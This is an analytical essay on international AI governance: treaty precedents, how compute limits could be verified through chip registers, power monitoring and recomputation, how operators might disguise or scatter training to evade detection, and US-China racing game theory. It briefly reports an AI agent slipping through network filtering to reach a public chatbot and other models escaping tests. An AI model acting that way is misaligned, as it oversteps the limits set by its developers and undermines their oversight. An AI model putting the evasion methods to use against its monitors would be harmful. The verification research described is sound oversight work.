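The best reply is that advanced chips can be counted. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, few companies can make them, and the chips sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, thinks that focusing on hardware could reduce the problem to one that nuclear inspectors have handled successfully. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on compute, admit that the comparison with uranium is limited. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find, and counting them does nothing about a model that has already been released, which can be copied much like a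 culture of bacteria.

AI is also mostly civilian and led by private companies, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. This difference is a serious objection to copying the early IAEA, but not to creating an international body. The OPCW has inspected private chemical plants since 1997, and nearly all of ICAO's work concerns commercial flights. A harder problem is that the same model can write advertisements and break into computer networks. Inspectors may find nothing suspicious in the equipment, because the danger depends on what someone asks the model to do.

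Of the ways AI differs from these other technologies, its speed of change is the one that proposals for a regulator address least well. The abilities of frontier models change within months, while the IAEA took six years to revise its rules after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and a new ICAO standard usually takes about two. A treaty can leave technical details to an annex that experts update without another round of ratification, as the aviation convention does. That would help with test methods and thresholds, but not much if the first version of the treaty took 17 years, as the chemical weapons convention did. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which favours a body modelled on the IAEA, accepts that AI moves much faster than diplomacy and adds that companies might capture the regulator.

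Critics also say that governments do not agree on the danger, because AI has caused no disaster comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* replies that the leading states agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security. That seems right about cyberattacks but much less so about loss of control, which the American delegate at the UN Security Council has dismissed. Even after Hiroshima, the Baruch Plan failed, so a shared sense of danger is not enough to secure an agreement.

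Zaidi and Dafoe raise a less familiar difficulty. Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, so it can accept a limit. Nobody has identified a similar point for AI, beyond which further advances add little. If every improvement in a model brings more wealth and military power, the leading countries will always have a reason to postpone an agreement.

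### Which features could transfer

| | Who checks | Does it cover the great powers? | Time to start | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan** | The authority's own staff | Yes, completely | Never started | Neither side would give up the bomb first |
| **IAEA** | International inspectors | Only at selected sites in the five nuclear-weapon states | 4 years from Eisenhower's speech | Undeclared sites; states that expel inspectors |
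| **Chemical weapons** | International inspectors, including in private plants | Yes | About 17 years | Syria kept using chemical weapons |
| **Biological weapons** | Nobody | Yes, but only on paper | 3 years from signature | The secret Soviet programme |
| **Aviation** | Auditors of national regulators | Yes, for civil aviation | 3 years; compulsory audits after 55 | Can miss a regulator's dependence on a company |

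Aviation offers the best precedent for everyday rules on frontier models, and Trager and colleagues' certification scheme already follows it. An AI body could start with standards alone, as ICAO did, and add compulsory audits later. But its members would find it much harder to shut out American AI than to shut out Thai airlines.

Audits of governments are probably not enough for the few sites where a mistake could be catastrophic. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more useful precedent for these sites, because it provides for routine inspections of private plants and protects commercial secrets. An AI inspector would need to check whether a developer had run the required tests and contained its models properly, but would not usually need to know how the developer had trained them. It is uncertain how far inspectors could check these things in practice without also learning about the training.

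The IAEA's method of accounting for nuclear material could be applied to chips but not to models. Its experience in Iraq is also a reason to give inspectors access to undeclared sites from the start, since states that dislike such access can stay out of a later protocol. The Biological Weapons Convention is mainly a warning, because it banned the weapons without setting up checks and so gave the Soviet Union's rivals no protection from Soviet cheating. Such a ban may still discourage honest governments.

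None of these bodies has regularly inspected a technology that the great powers considered essential to their own security. The closest precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of missiles and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The treaty covered only some of their weapons, and the United States left it in 2019. Still, it suggests that Washington and Beijing might accept inspections by each other that they would refuse from a UN agency, provided that each received as much access as it gave.

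## Whether compliance could be checked

Inspecting each other's data centres would reassure the United States and China only if the inspectors could detect violations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political prospects of an AI agreement can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. Under most agreements on frontier AI, states would need to know whether anyone had secretly carried out a large training run, whether each declared model had gone through the tests its developer promised, and whether anyone was running a dangerous model on a large scale.

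*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, divides the problem into declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, a verifier has to confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as the operator says, and that the test results are genuine. The verifier must also account for everything that known data centres do and make sure that nobody has hidden others, because even a perfect check on declared models would miss a dangerous one that was not declared.

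Verification can show only whether a developer followed a rule. Inspectors may be able to confirm that a model scored below an agreed limit, but, as Baker and colleagues point out, someone else has to work out whether the rule deals with the danger.

### The size of a large training run

Until January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government. Some proposed treaties would go further and ban large runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set such a limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

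An H100 chip can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that each one averages 4 × 10¹⁴:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer with 29,000 chips could therefore finish in 100 days. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kW, and that cooling adds roughly 60%. The whole site would need about 46 MW, as much as nearly 40,000 American homes. Cooling needs vary a lot, so the figure could be from 38 to 61 MW.

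Spread over two years, the same training run would need a smaller site, with about 4,000 chips drawing a little over 6 MW. Parshall estimates that two years is about the longest run worth starting under a strict treaty, because a competitor who started later with better chips and methods would finish before a longer run did.

### How ready the methods are

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. Researchers have tested several methods since then. The table combines Ansari's ratings with those newer results and with Baker and colleagues' assessment of methods that rely on people.

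| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns new chips and where they went | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Site visits | Whether the hardware matches the declaration | Ready now |
| Satellite images and power data | Undeclared sites | Ready for large sites |
| Power sensors | Whether chips are training a model | Successful tests on single chips |
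| Partial recomputation | Whether a declared run happened as described | Tests on small models |
| Monitoring built into chips | How much computing a chip has done, and what kind | Years of development needed |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Ready now, effectiveness unclear |

### Finding the chips

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC does most of the other manufacturing. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new chip and track it to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work even if a treaty set a low compute threshold.

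Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify the owners of many of the others, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a small share of the total, but more than 30 times as many as the example run needs. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI has located only 15% of the chips.

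Timing a chip's replies can help establish where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is close by. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes simpler checks that governments could first try on exported chips. They could inspect a data centre by video, which is a relatively established method, or ask a buyer at short notice to send back a particular chip, which is a new idea. A buyer who had secretly passed the chip on would struggle to return it.

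Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. An automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10 MW figure rests on this single study, and that satellites might miss much larger sites if someone concealed them. Satellites would probably detect the 46 MW site in the example but might miss the 6 MW version.

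Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Nearly a million American commercial buildings use that much on average, but very few use it so steadily. In one measured sample, only 0.8% of the larger buildings had a nearly constant load.

Utilities already do something similar. Cannabis growers in British Columbia once stole about 850 GWh of electricity a year, at sites that each drew roughly as much power as 16 AI chips. The local utility cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power entering each part of the network with the power that customers' meters recorded.

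Electricity records can't settle every case, because a large factory's normal demand could hide the demand from a few chips on the same site. Inspectors would have to visit some of these places. In many of the scenarios Parshall considered, the number of visits was similar to the 30,000 or so workplace safety inspections the US government carries out each year, which is a lot but clearly possible.

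This method would help a government police companies on its own territory much more than it would help a rival government check that government's compliance, because a state that wanted to hide its own project would have power over the utilities that keep the records.

Site visits are the least experimental option, and seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include them. But visits take a lot of staff and show only what is there on the day. An inspector can count the servers but needs other evidence to know what they are computing.

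### What the chips are doing

A chip's pattern of electricity use differs between training a model and running a finished one (inference). During training, the chip repeatedly works through some data, calculates how to improve the model, and updates the model's parameters. The update draws less power than the other steps, and inference has no such step.

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested whether an operator could disguise training. Several researchers have since run such tests on real hardware.

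Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and power, to distinguish training from other work. Their accuracy across nine types of chip was 98.2%, but it fell to between 43% and 87% for the disguises that were hardest to detect. They assumed that the operator could not falsify the readings, and ensuring this would require new security features in the chips.

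A sensor outside a chip can help show what kind of work the chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, and could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. Their best detector identified each disguise at least 98% of the time.

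Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the reverse approach. The monitor is trained on a recording of a chip's permitted work and flags anything different, so inspectors don't have to predict how someone might cheat. On a single H200, it caught all 188 periods of hidden training on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the original recording was wrong, the monitor could miss hidden training and still appear to work normally, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

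If 29,000 chips each had a monitor that gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 79,000 false alarms a day. They would have to combine readings from many chips or measure the electricity supply of the whole building.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied the second option in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). In a conventional large training run, all the chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second, which gives the site's power use a rhythm. In simulations, a meter on the building's supply detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms 1% of the time. Over a full day, even the best disguise hid training only 13% of the time, and small experiments suggested that it would roughly double or triple the compute needed, or increase it even more. Nobody has yet confirmed these results at a real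 data centre.

It is harder to work out how much computing has taken place. Suppose a company's declared work could plausibly use anything from 60 to 100 units of energy, and the meter reads 100. The declared work may have used all of it, or it may have used 60 while something hidden used the other 40. In general:

largest possible hidden work = (uncertainty about declared work + uncertainty about overheads) ÷ lowest energy cost of one hidden operation

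Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because some calculations run faster than the declared kind. When they assumed that inspectors could also rerun the declared work under known conditions, along with other restrictions, the figure fell to about 6%, which is still equivalent to about 1,700 chips in the example cluster. Power sensors are therefore good at detecting problems, but inspectors also need other methods to confirm compliance.

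### Checking what a developer declares

A developer can save copies of a model at intervals during training and record the data used between each copy and the next. Inspectors then choose some of these intervals, repeat the calculations from the earlier copy and check whether the result matches the later one.

Inspectors could rerun a random sample of stretches instead of the whole run. If a developer falsified ten stretches out of 1,000, rerunning 100 would give inspectors about a 65% chance of finding at least one, and rerunning 260 would raise that to about 95%. But rerunning even a tenth of the example run would occupy 2,900 chips for 100 days, so random checks on this scale would be very expensive.

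Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce the computation needed by taking quick "fingerprints" of a model's behaviour during training and asking for a full rerun only occasionally. Inspectors can also use the method to find out whether the developer trained on a particular piece of data. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, so it remains unproven on frontier models, which are far larger.

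The same idea works for finished models. A company might promise to release only the model that passed a safety test, and inspectors would want to confirm that customers were using that one. They could give their own copy of the model the same questions and compare the answers. Small rounding differences between computers complicate this comparison, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that an operator could use unexplained differences as cover for extra computing.

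A regulator could check which model a company is running by reproducing the model's answers, either exactly or with an allowance for small differences. *DiFR* (2025) takes the second approach. From only 300 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces, it could almost always distinguish a compressed version of a model from the original. The technique is quite mature for this purpose, but it does not show that the original safety test was any good, and it cannot find a model that the company never declared.

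### Monitoring inside the chip

A chip that securely recorded its own work would make many of these checks easier. Some Nvidia chips already have a protected area where a model can run without the operator seeing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at less than 7% when running a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. But Ansari found that the technology could not yet protect work split across many chips, such as frontier training, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* likewise describes it as practical only for smaller models.

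A secure counter of all the operations a chip performs would take longer to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it, and another four years to get the new chips into enough data centres. Governments that started in 2027 might have to wait until between 2032 and 2035. Baker and colleagues see more promise in the short term in devices that inspectors could attach to existing hardware, including ones that record the data passing between chips.

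Built-in controls also create political problems. A chip that stops working without an official licence would help enforce a treaty, but whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### People who know

Whistleblowers could expose violations without any new technology. A secret project with 29,000 chips would involve engineers, builders and suppliers, any one of whom could reveal it. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions, and intelligence agencies could gather evidence without the other country's consent.

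Baker and colleagues think these methods could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but admit that nobody knows how well they would work. Whether employees report a breach depends on how many of them know about it and how loyal they are, and those in an authoritarian country would take a much greater risk by speaking up. A government whose intelligence agencies catch a rival cheating may be unable to convince other countries without revealing its sources.

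One proposal would combine six sources of evidence: security features in chips, devices that record data traffic, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If fully developed, each could provide meaningful evidence on its own, and an operator would have to defeat all six at once to hide a violation. According to the proposal, a determined state could probably get around the technical ones for now.

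### How a fixed threshold ages

Even a threshold that inspectors could enforce would weaken as training became more efficient, which is why Scher and colleagues proposed limits on research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year.

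If this continued, a developer could match the model from the example after about 19 months at a site that drew less than 10 MW, the level below which satellite detection becomes unreliable. The compute used would also be well below the 10²⁶ threshold, so the developer would not have to report anything.

Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that the compute needed falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when training data and model size stay the same. The table shows how three years of progress at each rate would affect the example run.

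| Yearly gain | Compute needed | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 46 MW |
| 1.6 times | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7,100 | 11 MW |
| 2.7 times | 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,500 | 2.4 MW |
| 10 times | 10²³ FLOP | 29 | 46 kW |

The highest estimate comes from MIRI, which proposed the cap on training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level on an index of AI ability, and suggests that this amount might fall 60-fold each year. After three years at that rate, a single chip could do the job in about two weeks. Extrapolating that far seems unwise, and the overall figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels.

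The figures differ partly because Gundlach's deliberately leaves out better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress. A regulator should probably pay more attention to the higher figures, since saving compute through better data doesn't make a model less dangerous.

Algorithmic progress may help small projects less than large ones. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a decade of progress could produce only a 20-fold gain for very small training runs, but a gain of thousands of times for the largest. If so, simple extrapolation overstates what someone with a few dozen chips could do.

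A threshold of 10²⁶ would still cover the newest frontier models as long as developers kept using more compute to build them. But it would gradually stop covering models as capable as those that worried governments when they set it.

Compute used after training causes a related problem. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the thresholds in EU law and the former American order ignore inference, the compute a model uses to produce answers. A model can often solve harder problems if it spends longer on each answer or makes several attempts. In Ansari's illustration, a developer could train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and use extra inference to give it an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training.

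### Measuring ability instead

A treaty could avoid some of these problems by measuring what models can do. One possible measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen before. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time has a perplexity of 8.

Inspectors could calculate perplexity automatically, without writing harder questions each time models improved. But the score depends on the text they choose, and a developer could improve it by training on similar text. Perplexity also misses much of what a model gains from later training or from access to tools. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer network.

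A combined score from many tests, like the index MIRI used, would cover more abilities, but developers could train their models to do well on those tests. Direct tests of dangerous abilities come closest to measuring what governments care about. They are also the easiest to fail on purpose, so inspectors would need enough access to find out whether a developer had hidden an ability.

Some proposals limit the speed of a whole computing cluster rather than the size of a training run. Two that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban clusters above 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, respectively, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at full speed. Inspectors could check compliance simply by counting chips. A cap would limit how quickly anyone could build a much more capable model, although a cluster's speed is not a direct measure of danger.

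The most practical approach is probably to use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what happens next. Ansari likewise thinks compute thresholds are useful for a first selection but inadequate on their own.

### Open-weight models and scattered computing

Once an open-weight model is public, inspectors might notice someone running it on thousands of chips, but not someone running it on a few. *Beyond Training* reviews 20 ways to monitor or control models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already sell or operate, but Ansari judged none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its built-in safeguards. A treaty would therefore have to require proof of testing before publication, and could control only large-scale use afterwards.

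Developers can also divide training among many small sites that exchange results only occasionally. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that they could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold this way, using hardware too small for the proposed monitoring rules to cover. Stricter limits are cheaper to break in secret, which is a problem for people who want a low cap. Exceeding the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty would take less than $2 million worth of hardware, compared with $3.8 billion for the one in California's frontier AI law.

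The same study argues that governments could close most of this gap by combining whistleblowers, surprise inspections and intelligence with chip registers that record memory as well as speed. Parshall's work on electricity records gives this some support, at least where utilities cooperate.

Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise than conventional training. A model attempts many tasks, and its developer adjusts it according to the results. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which look like ordinary inference and can run at separate sites without constant contact between them. A meter designed to detect the regular rhythm of conventional training might miss reinforcement learning. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that such a meter detects a repeating schedule rather than training itself.

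Rerunning samples of declared work is a better answer because it does not depend on any rhythm. Scher and colleagues' treaty would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new models. That would close a legal gap, but inspectors would still have to find this training.

Inference spread over many sites is similarly hard to check. Auditors could examine how much computing power each cloud company supplies to its customers, then compare samples of a model's answers with those of the declared version. Such audits are still a new idea and would not cover a government that ran the model in its own buildings.

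### Protecting secrets

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an ideal scheme as one that lets a country confirm its rival is following the rules without exposing either side's most important secrets. This is difficult because the evidence that would reassure a rival is often what a developer most wants to hide. A complete training record, for example, would show a competitor how to build the model.

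Even a power sensor could be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered the design of AI models from the physical signals chips give off.

One way to limit what inspectors learn is to keep the evidence inside the data centre. A small computer there could analyse the sensor readings or rerun part of the training, and inspectors would leave with only a pass or a fail. Both countries would have to trust that computer, so Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that the two sides examine and guard together. Someone would still need to investigate a fail.

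Trust in the hardware is a harder problem. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the leading AI chips, and China could reasonably suspect that any monitoring Nvidia built into them had hidden functions. External devices look more acceptable because engineers from both countries could take samples apart before installation. Ansari argues that such equipment need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves clear evidence, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

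Military sites are the hardest case. Governments are very unlikely to let a rival's inspectors watch computing for weapons or intelligence, but a complete exemption would give them an obvious place to train a forbidden model. A treaty could instead limit the number of chips at each exempt site, and inspectors could count the chips going in without seeing what they were used for. With 1,000 chips, the example run would take almost eight years. The treaty would also have to limit the total number of chips across all exempt sites, and governments would have to lower both limits as training became more efficient.

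## Whether common rules would cost the leaders their lead

Even if inspectors could catch every violation, a government might refuse an agreement because it would lose too much by obeying it. American officials object that global governance would hold back innovation, and President Donald Trump says regulation could let China overtake the United States. Their objection contains three claims: that rules slow everyone down, that they slow honest countries more than cheats, and that the leading country has the most to lose.

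One of these claims can be true while another is false. If a rule delayed every developer in the world by a month, people would get better AI a month later, but the developers' ranking would stay the same.

### What two pauses cost OpenAI

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, which gives a rough idea of how much caution slows a developer down. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The company used the time to strengthen its research systems and attack them to find weaknesses. Its largest planned run stayed on hold afterwards while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

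OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules.

OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work, which it said increased the computing power needed for that work by about 20%. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that the overhead varies a lot between tasks. On a fixed number of chips, a job that used to take 100 days might take 120. The company-wide effect would be smaller because the system doesn't monitor everything.

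A 20% overhead is a lot of money at this scale, but it is small compared with the pace of progress in algorithms and the American lead in computing power. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, progress in algorithms makes up for the overhead in a little over two months. The United States has about five times as much computing power as China in the world's largest AI supercomputers. If the overhead applied to all of the American computing power and none of the Chinese, the United States would still have more than four times as much available as China.

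The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its latest models, though customers could still use its products. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the pause ended on 1 October.

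The pause set OpenAI back further than its length suggests, because the company decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one. On 28 September it also delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

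Anthropic said in August that it didn't need to slow down. But its models also escaped from tests, and Beijing Business Today reports that it then paused non-essential training and moved about 150 engineers from building products to safety and reliability work.

Nobody outside the companies can say how much business they lost by pausing. According to Liu, investors were already disappointed that OpenAI's revenue had reached only $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion. But that quarter ended in June, before either pause, so the figures show why OpenAI might hesitate to pause, not how pausing affected its business. Some Chinese commenters suspected that a company could describe a disappointing training run as a safety pause. If they were right, the pauses would make caution look more expensive than it is.

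The pauses are also an imperfect guide to how much regulation would slow developers down. OpenAI stopped partly to repair safeguards that had failed, and a rule requiring better safeguards from the start might have avoided some of the disruption. Testing before release also disrupts a developer less than a pause does. The developer loses a few weeks of sales but can keep working on its next model while outsiders examine the finished one.

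Rules slow developers down, but the effects seen so far are weeks of delay and the use of part of a computing budget. Limits designed to slow AI progress would set developers back much more.

### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The estimate is almost a year old and excludes unreleased models, so seven months is only a rough guide.

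OpenAI's two pauses lasted about three weeks in total, or roughly a tenth of a seven-month lead. The United States probably lost much less than that, because other American developers kept working and the national lead depends on the best American model, whoever makes it.

A longer slowdown could erase the American lead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability. If American developers alone slowed down and lost a year, a seven-month lead would become a five-month deficit.

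China seems to be much further behind in chips than in models. In January, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). American export controls are meant to preserve the US lead in chips by keeping the most advanced ones, and the tools for making them, out of China. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap in AI.

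Chinese models are only months behind American ones despite China's shortage of chips. Chinese companies can get around part of the shortage by exploiting loopholes in the export controls and by using their chips more efficiently. American officials and companies also accuse them of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation can save a follower effort even if it has fewer chips than the leader.

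American export controls on chips have probably slowed China, since training and running frontier models takes a lot of compute. But nobody can observe what Chinese laboratories would have built with unlimited chips, so it is hard to say how many months the controls have added to the American lead. They also give China a strong reason to develop its own chips, which could make the controls less effective over time.

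Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens its controls on chips, stays ahead and is more likely to engage China successfully on safety. In the other, Chinese companies exploit loopholes in the controls and catch up. The scenarios illustrate an argument but don't test it, and Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips. They still support the view that the United States could accept a common testing requirement and keep its largest advantage, because the requirement would not give China any chips.

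### Whether the leader loses most

Suppose a common rule requires two months of testing before anyone releases a model above a certain level of ability. An American laboratory reaches that level in January and releases its model in March. A Chinese laboratory reaches it in August and releases its model in October. The rule delays both releases by two months, so the American laboratory keeps its seven-month lead.

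If the rule binds only the American laboratory, the Chinese model comes out in August and the gap shrinks to five months. So the leader has good reason to care whether the rule covers its rival, but being ahead doesn't by itself make the leader lose more.

A ceiling on ability would hurt the leader much more. The American laboratory would have to stop at the ceiling in January, and the Chinese one would catch up in August. The United States would lose its whole lead even though both countries obeyed the rule. If the ceiling rose before August, the United States would keep part of its lead, so it would want to know in advance what would allow the ceiling to rise.

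The leader may also expect its lead to grow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic chief Amodei says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models are getting better at building the next generation. If a country that is slightly ahead can use its AI to pull further away, a ceiling would take away that future advantage as well as its present seven-month lead. This is probably the best reason for Washington to think that the leader loses most, but Amodei gives the same rapid progress as his reason for slowing down, because he fears it could outrun people's ability to control it.

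### When cheating pays

A simple game shows when honest countries need to worry about cheats. The United States and China each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The invented numbers below represent how much each country values the result, with the United States first in each pair.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
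| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

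Inspection can change the result. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, and that the other country then starts racing too. The cheat gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, so on average it can expect:

4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*

Restraint is worth 3 and cheating is worth 4 − 3*p*, where *p* is the chance that inspectors catch the cheat. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is more than one third, so inspectors don't have to be perfect. If they catch the cheat half the time, cheating is worth 2.5.

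Current detection methods might reach a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a power meter that missed the best-disguised training 13% of the time. Even if a cheat had a 50% chance of hiding its data centre completely, that meter would catch it about 43% of the time. But real inspections may not work as well as simulations, and the risk of being caught deters a country only if its rival would respond.

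The timing of detection also matters, because a cheat may gain a head start before being caught. Suppose a cheat caught late still gets 2 instead of 1. Cheating is then worth 4 − 2*p*, so restraint is the better choice only if *p* exceeds one half. If the head start is so valuable that a caught cheat gets 3, cheating is worth 4 − *p*, and no level of inspection makes restraint the better choice. The faster AI progresses, the sooner inspectors would have to find a violation.

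The country that keeps its promise gets 0 if inspectors miss the cheating and 1 if they catch it, or *p* on average. With *p* at 0.9, it gets 0.9, almost as much as it would have got if both countries had raced from the start. So weak inspection leaves an honest country worse off, but good inspection removes most of that risk.

### When trust is the problem

Racing alone may be less attractive than the first game assumes. Suppose that the winner would have AI it couldn't reliably control, or would face constant attempts by its rival to sabotage the project. If racing alone is worth only 2, the game changes:

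| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now neither country gains by racing while the other restrains, since it would get 2 instead of 3. But if the other country races, it is still better to race and get 1 than to restrain and get 0. Two outcomes are therefore stable: both countries restrain, or both race because each expects the other to.

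Let *q* be how likely the United States thinks it is that China will show restraint. Restraint is then worth 3*q*, while racing is worth 2*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Restraint is better only if *q* is more than one half. Two governments that would both rather cooperate could therefore race because neither trusts the other enough.

Inspectors in this game have to show each country that the other is restraining itself, but they don't have to frighten anyone into obeying. Openness can help even without penalties, for example if both sides publish their test results or let foreign experts visit their laboratories.

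A government's view of how dangerous AI is helps determine which game it thinks it is playing. If racing alone in the first game brings either a victory worth 4 or a catastrophe worth −10, and joint restraint avoids the catastrophe, then racing alone becomes worse than restraint once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 14, or about 7%. A government that puts the chance at 1% would still want to cheat. Whether an agreement would last therefore depends partly on how likely governments think AI is to escape human control.

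### What each government seems to believe

Trump talks as if winning the AI race would be enormously valuable. He has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins", according to ABC News. In September 2026 he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). He also thinks fears about AI are overblown, so he has little reason to think the danger makes winning less valuable.

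His position may be further from an agreement than the first game suggests. In that game, both countries prefer joint restraint to a race. A leader that expects to win might value the race at 3.5, above joint restraint, and would then refuse to restrain itself even if inspectors were certain to catch any cheating. Better verification would not persuade such a government, which would have to become more worried about AI or less sure of winning.

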